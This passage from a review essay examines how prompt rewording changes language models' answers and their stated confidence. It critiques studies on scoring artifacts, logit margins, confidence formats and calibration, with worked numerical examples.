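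The paper estimates that wording accounts for roughly half of the variance for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares are upper bounds, and they are easier to interpret as rates of disagreement between two versions of the same question. If a model is right 75% of the time, the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19. If wording accounts for half of that, then for two randomly chosen versions of a question, one is marked right and the other wrong about 19% of the time. The rate falls to about 9% if wording accounts for a quarter. Both rates cover the full mix of edits, including the most damaging ones.

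Combining edits usually made the losses worse. In a test of Qwen 3 8B on MMLU, some pairs of edits lowered accuracy by up to about 45%, and reversing the order of the edits could give a quite different result.

### Rewritten instructions, medical questions and gene lists

Multiple-choice questions have short answers. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, studied open-ended tasks such as coding and creative writing. They had one model rewrite each of 12,000 instructions ten times, which gave 132,000 prompts including the originals. A second model, Qwen-plus, answered every prompt, and a third scored the answers from 1 to 100. For each instruction, they then compared the mean score of its eleven versions, $m$, with the standard deviation, $s$. The best-fitting line was

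$$m = 93.6 - 1.083\,s$$

and it explained 70% of the variation. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law, meaning that prompts with better average results are also less sensitive to rewriting.

Part of this relationship is arithmetic. Suppose ten versions of an instruction score 90 and one scores 35. The low score reduces the mean from 90 to 85 and raises the standard deviation from 0 to 15.8. Scores also can't exceed 100, so when an instruction's mean is near 100, its scores have little room to vary. The standard deviation also includes random variation, because Qwen-plus answered each prompt only once.

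The researchers next looked for sequences of one to three words that were unusually common in instructions with high and stable scores. They found technical terms, such as "algorithm" and "protocol", and explicit directions, such as "compare and contrast". They advise writing "Validate function parameters" instead of "Check the inputs". These counts can't show that the words *cause* stability, since "algorithm" may simply mark a coding task. A follow-up experiment gives better evidence, because the variation in scores on coding tasks fell by 40.7% when an automated agent added such terms and directions to prompts. But the agent also made the requests more specific, for example by asking for bullet points, so it changed more than the wording. Some of the original rewritings did too, by adding irrelevant background or hedges such as "roughly".

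In medicine, the reported effects are smaller than the accompanying warnings suggest. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested five older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, on 100 questions from a medical exam benchmark for each type of edit. The share of valid responses was 98–99% with the original questions, about 96% after word changes and 93–95% after changes to sentence structure. If each figure rests on 100 answers, a fall from 99% to 96% is a difference of three answers, which could be chance for any one model. But all five models declined, so there is probably a small real effect. The abstract's claim that models often "break down" when sentences are reordered is hard to reconcile with a loss of four to six points.

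Some of the edits in the medical study also changed the meaning. The software replaced "fever" with its synonym "pyrexia", but it replaced "auscultation", the act of listening to the body, with "stethoscope".

The same problem affects *When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026), a study of gene rankings. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 each received a table of statistics on 127 genes and had to pick the 20 most likely to show a real difference between two kinds of tissue sample. At a temperature of 0, each model gave almost identical lists in ten runs of the same prompt. Between two similar prompts, GPT-5.2's lists shared 17 of the 20 genes, Gemini 3's shared 3 and Claude Opus 4.5's shared all 20.

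The runs were too consistent for random variation to explain Gemini's change. But the two prompts differed in meaning, not only in wording. The first instruction was to weigh the size of each gene's effect together with its statistical significance, and the second was to rank mainly by size and use significance only to break ties. A model that followed both instructions could reasonably return two different lists. Riasat acknowledges that the results may reflect this shift in criteria as well as sensitivity to wording. Claude's unchanged list isn't good evidence of robustness, because on a nearly identical request Claude picked none of the genes in the statistical reference.

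### How much of the effect comes from scoring

An edit can also change how a model phrases its answer, and a strict scoring program may mark a correct answer as wrong because of the phrasing. Suppose the program accepts only the exact reply "Danube". With "longer" in the prompt, 80 of 100 replies are "Danube". With "lengthier", 50 are "Danube" and 30 are "It's the Danube". The program reports a 30-point drop in accuracy, although the model chose the Danube 80 times in both cases.

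Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity arises in this way. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates that varied the instructions and the answer format but not the question itself. They scored the results both with conventional methods and with another language model. The conventional methods either extracted the answer with fixed rules or, for multiple-choice questions, compared the probabilities the model gave to the options. The other language model was given the question, the correct answer and the reply, and asked whether the reply matched the correct answer.

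The scoring method made a very large difference. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under conventional scoring. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with 0.5 points with the judging model. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores, which is impossible with so small a deviation and may be a misprint for 1.7.) For the four open models, the average correlation between model rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 with conventional scoring to 0.92 with the judging model. The two methods agreed closely on a set of maths problems, where the conventional program could recognise equivalent expressions. The problem is therefore rigid scoring, which a good rule-based program can avoid.

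With better scoring, the correlation for the same four models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. More importantly, individual answers can change even when average accuracy is stable. Hua and colleagues had people grade the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, at least one template led to a right answer and at least one to a wrong answer. The share was 48% on GPQA and 14% on ARC-Challenge, where average accuracy had barely changed.

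These percentages count a question as changed if even one of 12 replies differs, so they overstate the effect of switching from one template to another. Fleiss' kappa, the paper's agreement statistic for ARC-Challenge, gives a rough estimate of that effect. Kappa is 0 if agreement is no better than chance and 1 if it is perfect. With a kappa of 0.765 and accuracy of about 90%, two templates would disagree on about 4% of the questions ((1 − 0.765) × 2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Some of that disagreement may be variation between runs, because each template was run only once.

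The objection seems to apply in part to Brittlebench. Its scoring program looks for an answer letter between two tags, and several results suggest that missing tags account for some of the losses. For example, with worked examples in the prompt, quotation marks lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score to 10.7%. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so many of its replies probably contained no answer the program could read.

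A separate analysis of Claude Opus 4.5 also suggests that failures to extract answers account for some of the measured loss. Romanou and colleagues tested typos, deleted function words and stray spaces, leaving out questions for which their program couldn't extract an answer. Accuracy fell 2.8 points, from 92.0% to 89.2%. In the main results, the same three edits lowered accuracy by an average of 5.1 points, from a starting accuracy of only 78.6%. The two analyses may weight the benchmarks differently, so scoring may not explain the whole difference between the two losses. Still, the remaining 2.8-point loss suggests that heavy damage to the wording does make some answers wrong.

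Alkaeed describes a case where a word change left the diagnosis correct but altered the labels in the reply, so a strict grading program would have rejected it. The failures in Brittlebench's coding tests, however, were real. Word-level edits cut Llama 3.3 70B's success rate from 47.6% to 1.8%, largely because the model copied broken words into its programs. Xie and colleagues used a model to judge answers throughout, so rigid matching can't explain the variation in their results, though inconsistent judging might.

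The objection seems right about the largest swings in average accuracy, including those in the earliest reports of extreme fragility if those reports used similar scoring. It doesn't explain why people saw the answers to individual questions change from right to wrong.

### Why a small edit can change an answer

The simplest cause is a small margin between the two leading answers. An edit shifts their logits, and the most probable answer changes if the shift is large enough to reverse the gap between them. The table shows the effect of reducing the gap between "Danube" and "Dnieper" by 0.5 from three invented starting points.

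| Probability of "Danube" before | Gap in logits | Probability after | Most probable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 3.89 | 0.97 | Danube |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.71 | Danube |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.43 | Dnieper |

One edit can therefore have no visible effect on most questions but reverse the answer to a few. This would explain why accuracy can stay level while individual answers change, since some close calls flip from wrong to right and offset those that flip the other way.

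Liu and colleagues try to measure how much internal change a prediction can withstand. A model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, which its last layer turns into the logits. Their measure is approximately the largest change in the hidden state that keeps the change in the output probabilities within a chosen limit. In one example, they ask in two ways whether 9.11 is greater than 9.9. With the first wording, the model assigns a probability of 0.97 to "No", the right answer. When the second wording asks whether 9.11 is "significantly greater", the model assigns a probability of 0.73 to "Yes". By their measure, the first prediction could withstand about 3.6 times as much internal change as the second.

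Among 360 prompts on which the model was confident, this measure rose with the gap between the top two logits (a correlation of 0.62). Across 309 more varied prompts, the correlation was −0.40. The reversal makes sense because the measure tracks changes in all the output probabilities, and when a model spreads its probability over many tokens, each token's probability changes only slightly. The top token may still change easily, so the measure is a poor guide to whether an edit will flip an uncertain answer.

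Small margins don't explain why two prompts with the same meaning produce different logits in the first place. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* approaches this by comparing the hidden states for two such prompts, $h_0$ and $h_1$. For small differences, the change in the log-probability of a token $y$ is approximately the product of the gradient $g$ (how quickly the log-probability changes as the hidden state moves in each direction) and the difference between the states. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that product can't exceed the product of their lengths:

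$$\bigl|\log P(y \mid h_1) - \log P(y \mid h_0)\bigr| \lesssim \lVert g \rVert \, \lVert h_1 - h_0 \rVert$$

Suppose the gradient has length 0.02 and the hidden states for "longer" and "lengthier" are 10 apart. The log-probability of "Danube" can then change by at most about 0.2, so a probability of 0.80 would stay between 0.65 and 0.98. If the states were 70 apart, the probability could fall to 0.20.

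In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. An image classifier, by contrast, moved pictures of the same kind closer together through most of its layers. The paper concludes that language models are sensitive to wording because they fail to group equivalent prompts.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A high bound allows a large change but doesn't cause one, because the hidden state may move in a direction that hardly affects the answer. The approximation also holds only for small differences, and 70 may not be small. The comparison with the image classifier is uneven because the image distances ignore vector length, while the prompt distances appear to include it. Longer vectors in later layers could therefore produce some of the growth. The researchers reduced sensitivity by forcing the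 two hidden states to be equal at a chosen layer, but this removes a difference that the later layers would otherwise receive, so almost any explanation would predict some reduction.

The paper tested eleven models with up to 4 billion parameters, changing one, two or three words of each prompt by introducing typos or substituting synonyms. Typos moved the hidden states further than synonyms did, which the paper attributes to the way typos break up tokens. Formatting errors fell in between. Typos also did more damage in Brittlebench. Reordering tokens in the template moved the states further than replacing a token with a synonym.

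The template matters partly because it affects whether the model begins its answer with a letter, a bracket or a full sentence. This can raise or lower the scores of all the answer letters together, which may be why templates explained more of the variation in logits than questions did in the same paper. It also distorts any scoring method based on the probability of one exact token, so this cause of sensitivity overlaps with the objection by Hua and colleagues.

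When a model writes out its reasoning, a single token in the reply can decide the answer. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, using GPT-3.5 and 30 questions from each of seven tasks. They took one reply to each question, substituted every likely alternative token at each position, generated 30 continuations from each alternative, and recorded the final answers.

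In one question, the model had to identify an actress born on 19 June 1972. The right answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common outcome until the 34th token, where the model named Mia Sara instead. Nearly every continuation from there ended with the wrong answer. Less obvious tokens also mattered, as in a maths problem where the most likely answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket to add an unnecessary detail.

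Bigelow and colleagues found at least one abrupt change of this kind in 27–43% of replies on four benchmarks of maths and knowledge questions. The figure was 63% for joining the last letters of names, 7% for story writing and zero for a simple puzzle about coin flips. In several tasks, most of the changes came in the middle of the reply, and in three tasks many came near the end.

The experiment changed tokens in replies, not prompts, but a prompt edit could act through the same forks. Suppose the model first recalls the length of the Dnieper when reasoning about the two rivers. If it recalls the length correctly, it answers "Danube" 98% of the time, and if not, 5% of the time. With an 80% chance of correct recall, the overall share of "Danube" answers is 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 79%. An edit that lowers that chance to 60% lowers the share to 61%. Measuring only the probability of the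 final answer token would miss this effect.

### Which models are less sensitive

Qin and colleagues gave their 50 open models the same questions in five templates that differed in details such as capital letters and separators, and scored how much the strong interactions between words changed, on a scale from 0 to 2. An interaction scores 1 if it is three times as strong with one template as with the other, and 2 if it reverses direction. The models scored between 1.27 (Qwen 2.5 72B, instruction-tuned) and 1.75 (Mistral 7B), so these interactions changed a great deal even in the most stable model.

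Four factors went with lower scores:

- **Fine-tuning.** Almost all models trained to follow instructions were less sensitive than the base models they came from.
- **Size.** Within a family, larger models were less sensitive.
- **Dense architecture.** Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some parts of the network for each token, were more sensitive than models that use every part, even when the number of active parameters was similar. Qin and colleagues suggest that a small edit may send the text through different parts.
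- **Worked examples in the prompt.** The first example usually brought the largest improvement.

All four mainly stabilised interactions between a few words. Interactions among many words were the most sensitive, and they stayed that way.

Models with lower scores tended to give the same answer more often across templates, but the score does not measure changed answers. In most cases where the answer stayed the same, the majority of the strong interactions still changed substantially. This can happen when effects change in opposite directions and cancel out.

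Brittlebench offers a partial check on the four factors. Larger size helped a little. Typos lowered accuracy by 9.3 points for Qwen 3 4B, 8.5 for Qwen 3 8B and 7.5 for Qwen 3 32B. Worked examples reduced the loss from typos for all three Llama models but increased it from 7.5 to 18.3 points for Qwen 3 32B. An intervention that makes a model's internal processing more stable may therefore not make its accuracy more stable.

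Step-by-step reasoning helped only slightly. For Claude Opus 4.5, it reduced the average loss from the three word-level edits from 2.8 to 2.4 points. The edits also lowered the quality of the written reasoning, according to a judging model, which may be why the benefit was small.

The evidence on frontier models is thin. The most recent models in these studies are GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the study that included all three used a single table of genes. Brittlebench covered far more questions, but it ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its results may not apply to GPT-5 with full reasoning. None of these studies tested later models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and none replaced one word with a synonym in a frontier model's prompt and sampled the answers repeatedly.

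## Asking for confidence and recording the reply

The studies in the previous section mostly recorded answers. To measure how an edit changes stated confidence, the experimenter also has to ask the model for its confidence. That request is part of the prompt, so it can affect the stated confidence, the answer or both. Some replies contain no confidence number.

### A number, a percentage or a phrase

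Software can read a number easily and use it directly to compute ECE and AUROC. A full request might read:

> Which river is longer, the Danube or the Dnieper? On the first line, write only the name of the river. On the second line, write the probability that your answer is correct, as a whole number from 0 (certainly wrong) to 100 (certainly right). Write nothing else.

Less precise requests for confidence produce replies that are hard to process. In pilot runs for *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026), about 8% of replies gave a range, such as "85–90", or a non-integer when the prompt didn't ask for an integer.

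A percentage and a decimal between 0 and 1 can express the same confidence, but a reply of "1" means certainty as a decimal and only 1% confidence as a percentage. Requests often include an example such as "75%" to show the format. The example may pull replies towards that value, so both prompts in a comparison should use the same example.

The third option is a list of phrases:

> Here is a question, with the answer you gave earlier. Question: Which river is longer, the Danube or the Dnieper? Answer: The Danube. How likely is this answer to be correct? Reply with one phrase from this list and nothing else: almost certainly wrong (0–20%), probably wrong (20–40%), about even (40–60%), probably right (60–80%), almost certainly right (80–100%).

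Phrases are closer to how people talk about doubt, but their meaning is vague. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) has models give a number from 0 to 100 for each of eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", and compares their numbers with people's. Printing a range beside each phrase avoids this problem but hides any change within a range, such as a fall from 99 to 81 in the list above.

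Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, used both formats with Gemma 3 27B on about 8,000 trivia questions. The ten-phrase format had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71, and the 0 to 100 format had an ECE of 0.16 and an AUROC of 0.73, so neither was clearly better.

*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a much worse result for phrases. Seven small models answered 59–76% of trivia questions correctly when the prompt asked for their confidence as a percentage. When it gave them a list of ten confidence phrases instead, five of the models answered only 0.2–4.2% correctly. The wording probably caused the drop. The prompt asked how likely "the answer above" was to be correct, but this request was in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the question), so there was no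 answer above it. At least 96% of these five models' replies contained a readable phrase, so they probably rated their confidence without answering the question. Cacioli accepts that the result may be specific to this prompt.

### The scale and its round numbers

Models asked to state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 mostly repeat a few numbers. Dai and Wang tested six models on general knowledge, maths and common misconceptions, and the three most frequent numbers made up 78–92% of each model's replies.

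| Model | Most common value | Share of replies | Accuracy at that value | Different values used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 79% | 28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 76% | 24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 83% | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 79% | 17 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 71% | 15 |

Small models' numbers cluster even more. In Cacioli's tests, 91.7% of the readable numbers were 95 or higher, and two of the seven models never went below 50. Cacioli classifies all seven models' numbers as invalid, but the test is crude because it only checks whether each number is above or below 50. A model that stated 95 for every right answer and 60 for every wrong one would also fail, although its ranking would be perfect. The actual AUROCs were 0.53 to 0.68, so the few lower numbers carried some information.

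When a model's stated confidences cluster on a few values, the most common reply and the average can hide the effect of an edit. Suppose the model states 95 in 90 of 100 runs and 90 in the other ten. After an edit, it states 95 in 60 runs and 90 in 40. The most common reply is still 95, and the average has fallen only from 94.5 to 93, but the model now gives the lower number four times as often. The experimenter should therefore report the whole distribution.

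Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20. With GPT-5.2 on exam questions, it raised the entropy of the replies from 1.48 to 2.85 bits, which is like going from about three equally common values to about seven. It also raised their main score, averaged over seven models, from 0.76 to 0.82. This score is meant to measure how well confidence separates right from wrong answers after adjusting for task difficulty, but the paper's formulas derive both parts of it from stated confidence, so it is unclear how the adjustment works.

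The improvement in calibration may come mostly from the choice of bins. GPT-5.2's ECE on exam questions fell from 0.082 to 0.054 with bins of equal width, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 with bins holding equal numbers of answers. Llama 4 Maverick showed the same pattern. A scale from 0 to 20 still seems reasonable, even though each step is worth five percentage points, because models mostly answer in multiples of five on the longer scale.

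Unusual scales work badly. When the scale ran from 0 to 73, 71–83% of replies were still multiples of five. When it ran from 3 to 38, 9–21% of replies were clearly outside the range. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 left replies bunched near 100, which made them less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

Dai and Wang suggest that models prefer round numbers because such numbers are common in training text. Their evidence is that multiples of five also had most of the token probability. But a model normally replies with its most probable token, so its replies and token probabilities would agree whatever caused the preference.

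### The same reply or a separate request

Asking for the answer and the confidence together takes one call, and many applications do it this way. But the confidence request can change the answer, as it probably did in Cacioli's experiment. Asking for confidence in a later request avoids this, because the model has already answered.

*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) sorts 15 methods in this way. It suggests that confidence given with the answer may depend more on how many right answers a question has, because that number affects each answer's probability.

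A separate request for confidence can continue the conversation or start a new one that quotes the question and answer, as in the list-of-phrases prompt above. In a continued conversation, the number may depend on the conversation's length. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence changed mainly with the number of turns, not with the evidence.

A model's stated confidence may also depend on who appears to have written the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) presents the same answers either as the model's own or as part of the user's message. Its requests for a confidence percentage use "your answer" in the first case and "the answer" in the second, so the wording differs as well as the apparent author.

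Many researchers ask for confidence in a separate request, after the model has answered. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, show each model the question, the options and its earlier answer, then ask it to state its confidence using one of ten phrases. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) collects both a phrase and a number for each answer, so the two formats can be compared on the same answers.

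### Before or after reasoning

A number stated before any reasoning is a forecast of whether the model will get the question right. A number stated afterwards can take account of the reasoning and the answer:

> Which river is longer, the Danube or the Dnieper? Work through the question step by step. Then write the name of the river on one line and, on the next line, the probability that it is correct, as a whole number from 0 to 100.

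If the model's reasoning includes the two river lengths and expresses doubt about one, the model can state a lower confidence. A confident but mistaken argument may raise it. An edit to the prompt can therefore change the stated confidence by changing the reasoning, even if the final answer is still "Danube".

In the only reasoning model Cacioli tested, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, longer reasoning was associated with lower confidence (a correlation of −0.41, or −0.36 after adjusting for question difficulty). The model may reason longer about questions that are hard for it, so this correlation doesn't show that reasoning lowers confidence.

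If a separate request asks for confidence, the experimenter also has to decide whether to include the model's earlier reasoning. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* includes it for the reasoning model Magistral Small but gives Gemma only the short answer. A comparison between prompts should make the same choice for every prompt.

### One reading or an average

A single confidence reading takes little compute but is noisy when the model samples its replies. If readings have a standard deviation of 8 points, the average of 16 independent ones has a standard error of 2. Averaging also gives values between the round numbers. It doesn't correct overconfidence, because the average of inflated readings is also inflated.

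If token probabilities are available, the experimenter can calculate the average stated confidence without repeated runs. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* does this for confidence given as a percentage, weighting each possible reply from 0% to 100% by its probability. For example, if 95% has a probability of 0.6 and 90% has a probability of 0.4, the average is 93%.

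Confidence ratings from one conversation aren't independent, because the model's earlier ratings are in its context. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) compared repeating questions within a conversation with repeating them separately. The change in confidence differed significantly between the two methods for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (p = 0.036), but not for GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. A Bonferroni correction for three models lowers the significance threshold to 0.017, so the Claude result is also weak.

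The same paper reports that Gemini's ECE fell from 0.327 on the first separate repeat to 0.005 on the second. If the repeats were independent, they would have the same expected ECE, so a difference this large suggests a problem with the setup or scoring.

Another option is to ask for several estimates in one reply:

> Which river is longer, the Danube or the Dnieper? Write the name of the river. Then give three different estimates of the probability that it is correct, each from 0 to 100, and a weight for each estimate. The weights must add up to 100.

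If the model gives confidence estimates of 95, 85 and 60 with weights of 50, 30 and 20, the weighted average is 85. The three estimates depend on one another, so they don't replace three separate runs. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) compares weighted and unweighted sets of estimates with a single estimate, given either directly or after reasoning, to see whether asking for several reduces replies at the ends of the scale.

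### Fresh answers and fixed answers

In a *fresh-answer* design, the model answers again after each edit and then states its confidence. In a *fixed-answer* design, the experimenter supplies the same answer each time and changes only the words around it. The two can give different results for the same edit, because average confidence depends on the mix of answers:

$$\bar{c} = \sum_a P(a)\,c(a)$$

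Here $P(a)$ is the share of runs that give answer $a$, and $c(a)$ is the average confidence in those runs. Suppose 100 runs of each river prompt give these results:

| | "longer" | "lengthier" |
|---|---|---|
| "Danube" answers | 80 | 60 |
| Average confidence in "Danube" | 90 | 90 |
| "Dnieper" answers | 20 | 40 |
| Average confidence in "Dnieper" | 70 | 70 |
| Overall average | 86 | 82 |

Stated confidence falls by four points in the fresh-answer design. If the experimenter instead supplies "Danube" with both questions and the model states 90 each time, the fixed-answer design shows no change. The whole fall came from the model choosing "Dnieper" more often.

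The fresh-answer design measures how much the confidence users see changes when they word the question differently, and the fixed-answer design tests whether wording affects confidence in a particular answer. The fixed-answer design can miss a drop in confidence that matters to users. An overall average from fresh answers can't show that wording affected confidence directly. Reporting fresh-answer confidence separately for each answer helps, but the runs that end in "Danube" may contain different reasoning after the edit.

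A fixed answer must also be correct for the edited question. If the edit changes "longer" to "shorter", "Danube" becomes wrong and confidence in it should fall. Deliberately supplying wrong answers is a separate test of whether confidence tracks correctness.

In Xia and colleagues' robustness test, the model gives a new answer under each of ten instructions, and the test compares confidence only among answers that mean the same as the first one. They describe this as holding the response constant, but their formula combines the two designs. Comparing only matching answers removes the effect of changed answers and also leaves out the cases where the instruction had the largest effect.

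### The multi-variant audit

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, used fresh answers to audit 15 open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their main results on confidence cover five models: Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-4-mini, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The benchmarks were SST-2 (whether a sentence is positive or negative), MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another), AG News (news topics), and the exam questions of ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro. Each model answered the same 500 questions from each benchmark with five versions of the prompt:

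- a paraphrased instruction, which served as the baseline for the exam questions
- the instruction moved to a different position
- three worked examples before the question
- a changed output format, which for exam questions meant step-by-step reasoning
- no explicit instruction, only a cue such as "The answer is:"

The confidence request came in a follow-up call and didn't vary with the prompt. The request was for a decimal from 0 to 1 in the main version and for a percentage in a second set of runs.

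The audit counted how often a program could extract a number from the reply. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, this depended heavily on the earlier prompt. The table shows the percentage of replies from which the program could extract a number. The last column is for the percentage request, and the others are for the decimal request.

| Benchmark | Paraphrase | Instruction moved | Three examples | No instruction | Paraphrase, percentage request |
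|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.2 | 94.2 | 94.0 | 98.8 | 32.4 |
| MNLI | 4.6 | 34.6 | 94.8 | 100 | 13.4 |
| AG News | 0.6 | 36.6 | 86.6 | 99.4 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 20.6 | 100 | 95.4 | 100 | 77.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 42.4 | 99.6 | 28.6 | 95.2 | 64.2 |

The rate averages 66% across the four decimal columns, which obscures the near-total failure on three benchmarks. The paper doesn't establish the cause. For the exam questions, the paraphrase included an instruction to answer with "only the letter", which no other prompt contained. Mistral may have kept following that instruction when next asked for a number. The follow-up also allowed only eight tokens, so a reply that began with a full sentence would have been cut off before the number.

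In the audit, stated confidence on MMLU-Pro was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, counting only prompts for which at least 80% of the replies were readable. MMLU-Pro has up to ten options per question, and the five models got 16–29% right. Adding the gaps to these accuracies implies an average stated confidence of roughly 83 to 98. A model that always states about 90 will show a large gap on a hard test and almost none on an easy one, so the gap depends on the benchmark's difficulty as well as on the model. On the other four benchmarks, stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than token probability and sometimes worse.

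When asked for a percentage, all five models were still overconfident on MMLU-Pro, and four of the gaps changed by less than 10 points. Llama-3.2-3B's gap fell from 60 to 32 points, but only one of its prompts passed the 80% threshold, compared with three before. Some of the drop may therefore come from the change in which prompts were counted, not from the request itself.

The audit also found that moving the instruction lowered accuracy by 6 to 47 points on SST-2 and AG News, but had no consistent effect on the exam questions. Model size was a poor predictor of stability. On ARC-Challenge, step-by-step reasoning seemed to cut accuracy from about 80% to 14%, but Karmakar and Chatterjee found that their scoring rule missed answers inside sentences. Better extraction from the same replies raised accuracy to 76%. A confidence gap calculated with the faulty scores would have been about 60 points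 too large.

Dropping unreadable replies can also bias calibration estimates. In Cacioli's number format, 18.8% of right answers came without a readable confidence, compared with 10.1% of wrong ones. Applied to 600 right and 400 wrong answers, these rates would leave 487 right and 360 wrong. Accuracy would appear to fall from 60% to 57.5%, and the model would look more overconfident than it is. Experimenters should report the share of unreadable replies for each prompt and keep the full text of every reply so they can process it again.

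### Two wordings on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6

Kale (2026), in *Look It Up*, found a more reassuring result with larger models. Kale asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same 100 factual questions with two confidence requests. One request was to rate confidence between 0 and 1, and the other was to accompany the answer with a confidence score on the same scale. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.85 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude without web search, and at 0.84 and 0.86 with it. Kale concludes that the scores are reasonably stable.

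Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, and it is unaffected by any constant difference between them. If one wording gives confidences of 95, 90, 85, 80 and 70 on five questions, and another gives 85, 80, 75, 70 and 60, the correlation is 1 even though every score is ten points lower. Software that accepts answers with a confidence of 85 or more would accept three answers with the first wording and one with the second. Calibration would also change, because accuracy is the same while average confidence is ten points lower.

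A correlation of 0.85 is also compatible with large differences on single questions. If both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and the same average, their differences have a standard deviation of 15 × √(2 × 0.15), or about 8 points. Some of that may come from random variation or changed answers, since the models answered each question again for each wording. Asking twice with the same wording would show how much. The average difference between the two wordings would show whether scores were higher overall with one of them, and the average absolute difference would show how far individual scores moved.

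Kale's result is compatible with the audit's. The audit used much smaller models, and its requests differed more from one another, in scale and format as well as phrasing. It also compared the levels of the confidence scores, whereas Kale tested whether the scores rose and fell together.

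## How far stated confidence moves when the prompt changes

In the river example, replacing "longer" with "lengthier" cut the share of right answers from 86% to 68% over 50 runs of each prompt. Suppose the model's average stated confidence in the same runs fell only from 88 to 87, with a standard deviation of 6 for both prompts. The standard error of the difference is

$$6 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{50} + \frac{1}{50}} = 1.2$$

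so a fall of one point could easily be chance. An experimenter who recorded only confidence would conclude that the edit did nothing. But average confidence was 2 points above accuracy before the edit and is 19 points above it afterwards.

The confidence figures are much more precise than the accuracy figures, because stated confidence varies less from run to run than right-or-wrong scores do. The 95% confidence interval for the change in stated confidence runs from a fall of 3.4 points to a rise of 1.4, so any fall is probably small. The interval for the drop in accuracy runs from 2 to 34 points. Nearly all the uncertainty about how much the gap between confidence and accuracy widened therefore comes from the accuracy figures.

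Even the one-point fall in stated confidence could come entirely from the model answering "Dnieper" more often, if it states less confidence when it gives that answer. If its stated confidence had matched its accuracy, it would have been about 18 points lower with "lengthier".

### Ordinary edits

The same pattern occurs in real models. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, had GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B classify movie reviews as positive or negative. They compared the original reviews with versions from AdvGLUE, a benchmark whose edits are designed to cause wrong answers, without regard to confidence. The edits include changes to words and whole sentences, so they are heavier than a one-word swap.

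The researchers asked for confidence in four ways. In the direct method, they asked for an answer and a confidence percentage. In the step-by-step method, they asked for reasoning first. In the multi-step method, they asked for a confidence at every step of the reasoning and combined the numbers into one. In the averaging method, they sampled three step-by-step replies, took the most common answer and averaged the three confidences.

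| Model and method | Accuracy (%) | Stated confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, direct | 61.8 → 42.0 | 74.0 → 71.0 | 12 → 29 |
| Llama 3 8B, step by step | 44.3 → 42.0 | 88.2 → 87.2 | 44 → 45 |
| Llama 3 8B, multi-step | 49.0 → 48.1 | 80.2 → 81.3 | 31 → 33 |
| Llama 3 8B, averaging | 51.9 → 51.9 | 74.6 → 69.6 | 23 → 18 |
| GPT-3.5, direct | 100 → 86.3 | 92.7 → 90.4 | −7 → 4 |
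| GPT-3.5, step by step | 100 → 87.0 | 93.5 → 89.7 | −7 → 3 |
| GPT-3.5, multi-step | 100 → 86.3 | 90.3 → 85.6 | −10 → −1 |
| GPT-3.5, averaging | 100 → 85.5 | 94.6 → 90.7 | −5 → 5 |

Accuracy fell by 13 to 20 points in five of the eight rows and barely moved in the other three. Average confidence never fell by more than 5 points, and Obadinma and Zhu conclude that stated confidence is generally robust to such edits. This robustness is a defect for Llama with the direct method, because the gap between confidence and accuracy widened by 17 points, as in the river example. The case is less clear for GPT-3.5, which began underconfident, so a fall in accuracy brought the two figures closer together. GPT-3.5 started with a perfect score under all four methods, which is surprising for a set of difficult reviews. If the comparison included only reviews it already classified correctly, its accuracy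 could only fall.

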